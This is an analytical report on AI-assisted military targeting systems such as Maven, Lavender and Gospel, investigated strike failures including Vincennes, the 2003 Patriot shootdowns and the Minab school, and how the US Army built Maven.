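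The totals from Iran suggest that 5,000 targets a day is a capacity, not a rate of strikes. Central Command reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Manson recalled a total of about 6,000 after ten days. That leaves about 5,000 for the other nine days, or some 560 a day, about a ninth of the claimed capacity. The total was 7,800 by her March interview with Bateman and about 12,000 by early April. If the software could supply 5,000 targets a day, something else limited the rate of strikes, as Amdahl's formula predicts. The limit may have been the number of aircraft, the time people took to approve strikes, or the number of targets worth hitting.

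The first day is also a poor test of how fast Maven finds targets. Before a war, staffs spend months or years preparing target folders on fixed sites such as airfields and headquarters, and forces can strike many of these sites at once. Fast detection matters more for launchers that move after the war begins. Central Command did not publish how many of its 1,000 targets were of each kind. Manson said that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI", although the commander and a spokesperson confirmed that they were using AI tools.

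Comparing the first day with earlier campaigns has the same difficulty. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven, but campaigns can also differ in the number of aircraft in range, the supply of guided weapons and the strength of enemy air defences. An analyst would have to control for these differences before attributing the increase to Maven.

Manson reports that by April the United States had struck about 12,000 targets but had not achieved its announced aims, and quotes the former defence secretary Jim Mattis as saying that targetry is no substitute for strategy.

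### How accurate

Manson published the best-known accuracy figures for Maven in Bloomberg in February 2024. In tests, the software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The software did worse outside desert settings, which dominated its training images.

Despite that gap, the software could still have helped the corps, because it can scan images that analysts don't have time to view. Suppose there are 1,000 tanks spread evenly across a region, and analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images. If they recognise 84% of the tanks in those images, they find 84. A program that scans every image and recognises 60% finds 600. This suggests that software could search the whole region and analysts, who are more accurate on any single image, could check what it finds.

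But the 600 come with false alarms, and a single accuracy figure does not show how many. This may explain why early reports about Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an algorithm sent to the Middle East in December 2017 was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus, drawing on Manson, writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true of the same program. If a video shows 100 trucks and the software draws 200 boxes, 80 of them around trucks, it has found 80% of the trucks, but 60% of its boxes are wrong.

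A reviewer who confirms boxes can remove the 120 false ones but will not see the 20 trucks that have no box. Wartime records rarely show such misses, because a launcher that nobody noticed leaves no entry in a targeting log.

Performance also fell sharply in unfamiliar places. The first generation of models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%, according to Manson's book as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). If a force moves from a desert to a snowy forest, its software may therefore perform much worse on the first day, when its staff also know the area least.

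The 60% figure is almost three years old, and vision models have improved a great deal since. CSIS describes Maven's performance as dramatically better "by all accounts" but gives no newer test score. The military has its analysts work with Maven, but it has not published how well they do with it.

### Ukraine and Israel

Ukraine's Delta is the system closest to Maven. Volunteers and the Ministry of Defence developed it as a shared map that combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from people on the ground, and soldiers can open it on a tablet. In its basic form, it displays what others have reported, and officers decide what to attack. Ukraine has since added software that scans drone video for Russian equipment. The ministry said in 2024 that one such tool, Avengers, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, though that total may include repeated detections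 of the same tank.

Most of Delta's targets are military vehicles and positions near a front line from which many civilians have fled. A wrong label there is likely to waste a drone. The same error rate would endanger far more civilians in a crowded city, so a good record in Ukraine would not show that similar software is safe in Gaza.

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine had produced 100 in a day, half of which Israel attacked. The military has said that Gospel makes recommendations to an analyst, and that the aim is for the machine's recommendation to match the analyst's identification completely. A match is strong evidence that the target is valid if the analyst works from the raw intelligence before seeing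 the recommendation, but much weaker evidence if the analyst sees the recommendation first.

Lavender is the most disputed of these systems. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publication +972 Magazine that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. His report drew on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that after an internal check of a sample found the software right about 90% of the time, the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

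The Israeli military denied this account. It said it had no system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules.

Some of the disagreement may be about words, since a program that combines sources and scores each person could be called either a database or a prediction system. The disagreement about checking matters more, and outsiders cannot resolve it without the army's logs. The six officers were anonymous and each saw only part of the process, but their independent accounts of similar practices are substantial evidence. An official rule requiring an independent examination does not show that staff carried one out.

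If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked, though being marked did not necessarily lead to a strike. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Checking that the target is a man would miss most of the errors, because a man with no connection to an armed group would pass.

| System | What the machine proposes | What people check | Reported time per item |
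|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Labels on objects, and ranked ways to strike them | The label, then the target and the order to strike | No measured figure, only accounts of rapid acceptance |
| Delta with Avengers | Russian equipment seen in drone video | Whether it is a real target and worth a weapon | No reliable public figure |
| Gospel | Buildings and structures | Whether an analyst's own identification matches, according to the military | No reliable public figure |
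| Lavender | People suspected of being militants, according to officers | Mainly that the target is a man, according to officers. The military says analysts examine each one independently | About 20 seconds, according to one officer |

Some machine-generated labels are easier for a person to check than others. An analyst can compare the label "tank" with a picture, but a picture can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. To check that, the analyst would have to go through the messages and contacts behind the score, which takes much longer than 20 seconds. Analysts would therefore save the most time by skipping slow reviews for the tools that need them most.

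### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) is one of the few attempts to compare a conflict before and after AI arrived. It analyses US strikes in Somalia, comparing the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, published the analysis in November 2026. It also appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

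| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, there were 0.39 deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 before Maven to at least 31 of 153 after, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

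Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. These changes could have raised the number of strikes, the deaths per strike or both.

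A strike on 1 April 2018 killed a 22-year-old woman, Luul Dahir Mohamed, and her four-year-old daughter, who had caught a ride in a pickup truck. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that task force members watching live video of everyone who got into the truck mistook the woman and child for an adult man. People watching a screen can make this kind of mistake with or without an algorithm. The strike took place under loosened rules, and the Pentagon's inquiry found that the task force had followed standard procedures.

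Manson reports that the troops in Somalia disconnected the early Maven software soon after it arrived, and that it was often wrong when it was in use. So for part of the "after" period, Maven was installed but not in use. This makes it less likely that Maven caused most of the increase, though it could still have contributed later by finding more vehicles and people to strike.

The data have limits too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the people collecting it changed partway through the second period. Airwars also counted alleged strikes, some of which other forces may have carried out. It counted at least 104 deaths in the four years, but its archived page, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists at least 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only declared or likely US actions. The total of 104 therefore probably includes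 incidents with weaker evidence of American involvement.

US Africa Command's figures are far lower still and hard to believe. The Intercept, reporting on Airwars' data in 2020, wrote that the command had accepted responsibility for only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, the mother and daughter in the truck. Yet the command had recorded in its own documents seven allegations of harm to at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone, including harm from allied attacks.

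Shabibi's central conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, is sound. The Intercept's headline suggests that AI made things worse, but these figures cannot show that, and the article itself names other causes. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most surveillance was aimed at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

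If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it, which the software was not built to determine. A test of vehicle detection would count this as a success. Without Maven, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. A more accurate detector can therefore increase harm when its users treat an object near a battle as a threat.

### Software agents that propose targets

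In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps without a person directing each one. The agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems without waiting for questions, and use what they find to give a commander options within seconds. People keep the authority to decide on targets, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department said the system would undergo rigorous testing, so evidence of its accuracy was not yet available at the time of the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, noted continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

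Maven already has some of these abilities. Palantir showed in March 2026 how its agents could take detections from drones and recommend what to do next.

An agent's proposal is harder to review than a yellow box. Suppose an agent connects a sighting of a truck from last week, an intercepted phone call and today's "launcher" label, and proposes a strike. A reviewer would need to ask whether it was the same truck, whether the translation was right and whether the agent had ignored a report that the truck belongs to a water company. The last question is the hardest because the proposal may not mention that report. A list of sources, including those that contradict the proposal, would help more than a well-written justification.

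The agent also decides what to look for next, so it can compound a mistake that an analyst would make only once. If it accepts a label that wrongly identifies an object as a launcher, it may search for more evidence of a launcher and return with a stronger case. The reviewer then sees several consistent reports that all stem from the first error. Testers could measure this by planting a false label and tracking what the agent does with it.

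### What the missing records could settle

Supporters of these systems also make claims about civilian harm that nobody can check. In August 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that those people would have lived if opposition at Google had not delayed AI for drone video. The software might have noticed a child whom the analysts overlooked, but it might also have labelled the targeted car as a threat, and no one has published a test of it on that video. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, concludes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

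The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven's budget is classified, and for years the programme has been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests. Officials are releasing less information about strikes in Somalia as the number of strikes rises. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counted at least 207 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term, against 48 under President Biden, but found that Africa Command now sometimes omits the location and any casualty estimate. Among the strikes in Iran, the one on a school in Minab has the most public detail, but one case is not enough to estimate an error rate for 12,000 targets.

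Even with full disclosure, AI's effect on errors would be hard to measure. A staff may use AI mainly for moving targets, which are harder to identify than buildings, so a higher error rate in those strikes would not prove that AI caused the errors. A fair comparison would match strikes with and without a machine's nomination, on similar targets, in similar places and under the same rules. It would also include strikes avoided because a person or a machine identified a civilian in time.

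The military may already have the data to measure how carefully people review the software's nominations. Manson was told that every piece of data in these systems carries a tag, so that an investigator could trace what led to a decision. If the logs also record when a nomination appeared and when someone accepted it, a command could work out how long its reviewers take and how often they reject a nomination. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its nominations. If reviewers spent only two seconds on each one, the second explanation would be much more likely.

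## Investigated failures: USS Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab school

After a disaster, investigators can read the logs and question the staff, so they can trace a decision in far more detail than the public record of a war allows. They have done this for an airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988, two allied aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003, and an Iranian school that American missiles hit in 2026. People had some chance to prevent each error but missed it for different reasons.

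### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. A sailor reported a transponder signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Others then told the captain, William Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. He fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

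The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had climbed the whole way, inside its assigned air corridor, while sending a civilian code. The operator had left his equipment set to the range of the airfield at Bandar Abbas, so the military signal he picked up probably came from another aircraft, on the ground there. Fogarty concluded that after hearing "F-14", some of the crew unconsciously interpreted later readings to fit that identification, which he called "scenario fulfillment". He thought stress was a major factor. The ship was turning hard in a gun battle, and Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

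Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. That claim goes further than the Navy's inquiry did. Aegis had recorded an altitude and a transponder code that pointed to an airliner, but the crew had to draw that conclusion themselves. They misread or misreported the data rather than overruling an identification made by the system.

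The large screens in the command centre showed where the aircraft was but not how high it was. To find out whether it was climbing, a sailor had to read the altitude from a small display and compare it with an earlier reading. Teaching sailors to trust Aegis more would not have helped someone who believed that Aegis showed the aircraft descending. Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screens.

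Later analysts proposed another explanation for the false reports. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number during the encounter, and the old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. This could explain the error even if the crew distorted nothing, although the recordings do not establish which numbers each sailor saw. Stress probably still mattered. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had much the same radar information but was not in a gun battle, and he judged the aircraft to be no threat.

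### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake by accepting an incorrect classification. On 23 March 2003, a US Army battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

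Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that its transponder was probably not working, so the battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover weapons from around the world, including many that Iraq did not have. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had less practice in spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they could not check with their battalion headquarters because some of their communications equipment had not arrived.

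The crew had reason to hurry, since a real missile would have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them. But the British investigators concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Army had prepared its crews to act as they did. A US Defense Science Board review found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Such reliance on automation makes sense against a salvo of ballistic missiles, but in 2003 friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, criticised training that drilled crews in routine steps without teaching them to judge when the system might be wrong.

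*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET study by Lauren Kahn and two colleagues, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can detect, classify and engage targets automatically. According to the study, Army training and procedures favoured trusting the system, while the Navy's favoured the operator's judgment. Aegis crews write rules, called doctrine statements, that specify which tracks the system should flag or engage, and when, but they normally leave the decision to fire with a person. The study therefore attributes operators' automation bias partly to the organisation that trained them.

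The comparison supports the claim that two services can buy similar automation and end up with crews who use it very differently. It does not prove that the Navy's approach is safer, because Patriot batteries and warships face different threats and each service has had too few accidents to compare. Vincennes was an Aegis ship with people firmly in control, and it still shot down an airliner. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

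### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of one of the teachers. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168.

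The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility or released the Pentagon's inquiry. The fullest account comes from officials involved in that inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for a September article. The Los Angeles Times also published it, as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The sequence of events below comes from these officials unless another source is named.

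The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the same block still contained IRGC navy buildings, according to Just Security. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the wall separating the school from those buildings was built between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reported that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

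In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the alterations and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, from which staffs draw their targets. That database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. One possible reason is that few people were checking it. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, or to China and North Korea.

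The newspaper later reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because images of that age would come from about 2019, after the walls were finished and the pitch was painted. Either the images were older or less detailed than the report suggests, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it.

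In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left staff less time to finalise targets. They had to assess and approve more than 1,000 within days, according to The New Indian Express. They entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Staffs used to take hours to prepare such lists, but Maven did much of the work in several minutes.

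Ranking targets by an unchecked "IRGC facility" label gives a mislabelled school the same priority as a real naval post, though the speed of the ranking did not create the labelling error. Planners wanted to paralyse the IRGC's navy before it could respond, so the wrong label probably moved the site up the list.

The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high as analysts, targeteers, lawyers and commanders reviewed it. If they all relied on the same database entry, the later reviews added little to the first. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, simulated teams failed in a similar way when the same fast assistant had misled several members.

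**The civilian-harm specialists did not review the site.** These staff map where civilians are, estimate their numbers and find less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had closed most of their units, and the team at US Central Command fell from ten people to one. Hvylya's *Hegseth slashes Pentagon civilian protection staff by 90%*, drawing on The Economist, puts the team at a third of its earlier size. Central Command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, according to Talking Points Memo, so both figures may be right at different times. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning, so more staff alone might not have brought the school to its attention. The officials did not know whether a review by the team would have raised doubts about the site.

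Some Central Command staff believed that Maven would flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not say where this belief came from. It would have made the absence of a warning look like evidence that a person or a system had confirmed the record.

The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 on a school morning. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the UN mission found that the first missile hit the lower floor and the second, shortly afterwards, hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission ruled out a stray missile and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

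### The disputes over blame

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It judged that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, so its failure to update the intelligence and verify the target was reckless, not merely negligent. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

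The mission also concluded that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials Bloomberg cited described an old entry for a fixed facility and a general plan to hit the IRGC's navy. Both accounts could be true if a new report placed a commander in a building already listed as military in an old record. The new report would then have been a further error, which a linked database might not have caught.

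Neither account is complete. The mission's chair said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that its members had no access to Iran and relied on 73 witnesses, as well as images, documents and expert advice, for the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters. Such evidence is much better for establishing what hit the school than for establishing what American planners knew. The officials Bloomberg cited had seen the inquiry from inside, but they work for the institution under investigation and could share only part of what they knew.

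A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. Palantir may be right about its contract, but the new feature suggests that the check some staff had expected was technically possible.

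In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials blamed people and stale, human-curated data. The article adds that the military's AI is mostly designed to help identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was neither. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, likewise told Military Times that it looked like a strike on coordinates someone had supplied.

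They are probably right about where the error began. The officials Bloomberg cited were explaining why nobody caught it. Staff who were reassured because Maven gave no warning would have shown automation bias even if all its code worked. That would have been an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test.

Press accounts also disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. Military Times reported that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. None of these accounts shows that a language model selected the school. The retired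 general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but his statement does not establish how much that person checked.

The Pentagon's report could resolve much of this. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, yet Hegseth's advisers told staff it would not appear before the midterm elections on 3 November. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, and the 30 days would not start until it ends. Two weeks after the election, the lawyers Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still assessing the strike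 from the "available evidence".

### What might have stopped each error

These judgments are necessarily speculative, since nobody can rerun the events with one thing changed.

| Case | Different display | More time | Better-connected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Probably: a clear sign that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the reports | Possibly, but the captain believed an attack was minutes away | Possibly, through a live link to civilian air traffic control |
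| Tornado | Possibly, by showing how weakly the track matched a missile Iraq owned | Probably: the software would likely have reclassified the aircraft | Possibly, if headquarters had known where the Tornado was |
| Minab | Possibly, by showing when someone last verified the site | Only if staff had used it to consult new information | Probably, if the 2019 remarks had put the target on hold |

Linking the databases looks like the strongest single remedy for Minab, because the warning already existed. But a link alone might not have been enough. Analysts may have logged thousands of remarks about buildings, and most altered buildings are not schools. Staff preparing 1,000 targets could easily have overlooked one comment. The remark would have had much more effect if a rule had suspended any target with a reported change of use until a named person resolved the report. Such a rule would protect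 only sites where an analyst had noticed a change.

A display could have shown the age of the record beside the label, such as "IRGC facility, use last confirmed in 2012" (the year is invented). This would also have corrected the belief that Maven was checking. But if 400 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, hurried staff would soon learn to ignore it. A confidence score might have made things worse. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

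More time is the least certain remedy. The wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years before anyone was in a hurry, and another day spent rereading it would have changed nothing, though a brief check against new evidence might have. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor. Checking 1,000 sites against public sources and recent imagery, at five minutes each, would have taken about 83 hours, or a little over eight hours each for ten people. Some sites would need longer, and many military sites have no public trace. Even so, Central Command could probably have completed a basic check in the days available if it had assigned people to do it. Part of the problem was a lack of staff and instructions, which faster software does not provide.

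The same check would not have helped in the Vincennes or Tornado shootdowns, because the crews had minutes or less to decide. For attacks that fast, the safeguards have to be in the display, the classification criteria, the communications and the training beforehand.

### What single cases cannot show about rates

The Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured against engagements or against opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board credited the batteries with engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also engaged two allied aircraft, so 18% of the 11 engagements were against friendly targets, an alarming rate for a weapon. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 batteries, and the board estimated that Patriot radars had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Two errors in millions of opportunities is an excellent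 rate for a classifier. The board argued that even a very unlikely failure will happen when a system gets enough chances.

For Minab, even the number of errors is unknown. One school among more than 1,000 targets on the first day would be an error rate of about 0.1%, but only if every other target was correct. Investigators look into errors that kill many people or attract attention, so a strike on an empty warehouse with an outdated label may never lead to an inquiry. The UN mission attributes a second strike that day, on a sports complex in Lamerd, to the United States, which denies it. The number of strikes is not enough to estimate the number of errors either. Airwars found that far more sites were hit in the first days of the war than in any recent US or Israeli campaign, but cautioned in The Intercept (2026) that the number of targets alone does not predict the rate of civilian harm.

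The case also cannot show whether software made such errors more common. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because US databases did not contain the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand, but the strike went ahead. AI played no part in that error. Software could make such errors rarer by comparing every record with new images, or more common by helping a staff strike more targets before anyone rechecks the old records behind them.

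An audit could estimate the rate of errors in target records without waiting for another disaster. A command would draw records at random, including those for sites it never struck, and have people with no access to the original classification identify each site from fresh evidence. If they found no errors in 200 records, the command could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1.5%. A list of 1,000 targets could still contain up to 15 wrong ones at that rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the auditors would need to check about 3,000 records and find no errors.

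## Case studies and policy documents: joining technical and military expertise

Whoever audits a target list has to understand both the software that ranks the targets and the places on the list. Few people in any armed force know both. The 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army headquarters whose exercises shaped Maven, made the best-documented attempt to bring experts in each together. Emelia Probasco studied this effort for CSET, interviewing soldiers, officials and contractors in 2023 and early 2024 and watching one exercise. She concluded that building Maven was perhaps more of an organisational feat than a technical one.

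### Ninety-day cycles in the 18th Airborne Corps

The corps and its suppliers worked in 90-day cycles. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who was in charge of AI for the corps's artillery, set goals for each cycle instead of the fixed requirements of an ordinary Pentagon contract. Companies wrote software to meet the goals, and soldiers tried it in exercises that quickly showed whether it worked. The exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets.

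At least 21 companies took part in the programme. ECS Federal, the contractor that managed them, could quickly add or drop companies, and the programme sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches. Company engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises and joined them on deployments abroad, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. Probasco thinks this is probably why the interface was easy to use and followed the corps's existing procedures.

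Soldiers' trust in the software changed over time. At first, one soldier bluntly dismissed the idea of AI for artillery. Later, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, they switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. This is close to calibrated reliance, and they reached it by using the software repeatedly with someone nearby who could explain why it failed.

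General Erik Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets more than by software milestones. The developers could therefore change direction when another approach worked better. But a team that has to show efficiency has less reason to count the targets it nominates wrongly. Probasco, who left out details of the system because it was still in operation, gives no error rates, and the comparison of 20 soldiers with 2,000 also measures efficiency.

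She mostly interviewed people who had built or used Maven, and many of them were proud of it. Like many studies of successful projects, hers also lacks a comparison with a similar project that failed, so nobody can tell which of the corps's practices made the difference.

### What was hard to copy

The corps deploys at short notice to crises around the world, so it had an urgent use for the software and frequent chances to try it. It also had unusual leaders. Probasco calls O'Callaghan and Drew Cukor "trilingual" because they understood military operations, AI and government contracting. An officer who didn't understand contracting might know what to build but still wait years for a contract.

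Funding was another obstacle, because about 70% of it came through a research agreement that was not guaranteed to continue. Some companies started work before they had a contract, and others worked at a loss, which a small startup cannot do for long. Moving the project from intelligence analysis to artillery also took money that intelligence officials had planned to spend, and the two communities clashed over it. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general praised how the programme managed its contracts but recommended that it document its methods so that others could use them.

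Maven's funding is now more secure. According to CSIS, the Pentagon has made it a regular budget item and requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform for 2027. Other parts of the corps's method have spread more slowly. The exercises began in 2020 around a table in a headquarters basement and are now held three times a year, according to the Department of Defense. Yet in 2025 the corps's chief technology officer, Robert Braun, told a conference held by AFCEA, a defence communications association, that the Army was still "on the cusp" of an innovative culture. Congress has given the Pentagon more flexible buying powers in recent years, but Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers were worried officials were not using them.

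### Civilians in the headquarters

In *Digital Targeting* (2024), Anthony King, a professor of defence studies at the University of Exeter, examines how this cooperation affects a headquarters. He describes how General Christopher Donahue, Kurilla's successor, set up a data cell of soldiers and civilians in the corps and hired Jared Summers, a former Exxon executive, as chief technology officer. Summers held the post throughout 2022, when the corps was helping Ukraine from a base in Germany. Even with this team, the corps could not organise all its data or write the algorithms it needed, so it relied on Palantir. King argues that scholars have concentrated on autonomous weapons and overlooked the entry of civilian contractors into the kill chain, which has already happened.

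His other case involved much simpler technology. In late 2020, a British Army engineer brigade helped to organise mass COVID testing in Liverpool. A captain and a staff sergeant from its mapping cell first placed test sites according to population density. They then added health records and measurements of the virus in waste water, and found that the operation had favoured affluent districts, while infections were concentrated in poor ones. The brigade shifted its effort to the poorer districts. The two specialists also knew of gaps in their data, such as the lack of waste-water readings for Everton.

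In Liverpool, the brigade had a commander who asked "Where is the Covid?", two junior people who could turn that into a question about data, and civilian agencies willing to share their data. It did not routinely use machine learning. King accepts that the case does not carry over directly to war. In Liverpool, a badly placed test site wasted a day, and the brigade faced no enemy trying to deceive it.

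King's account of Ukraine is weaker on results than on organisation. He infers from press reports about a secret process that the corps may have helped to locate Russia's most senior general, Valery Gerasimov, before a Ukrainian strike on 1 May 2022. He also writes that an American HIMARS rocket launcher probably carried out the strike, but Ukraine did not receive its first HIMARS until June.

King, in *AI, Automation, and War*, calls the partnership between armed forces and technology companies a "military-tech complex" and expects it to become as powerful as the 20th century's military-industrial complex. Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), wrote that King is relatively conservative about how far AI will change war, and that the book's true value is its account of how the industry alters relations between civilians and soldiers. Those relations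 are already close. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives reserve lieutenant colonels, including Palantir's chief technology officer. Such people have the mixed expertise that headquarters lack, but their employers may also sell the software that headquarters have to evaluate.

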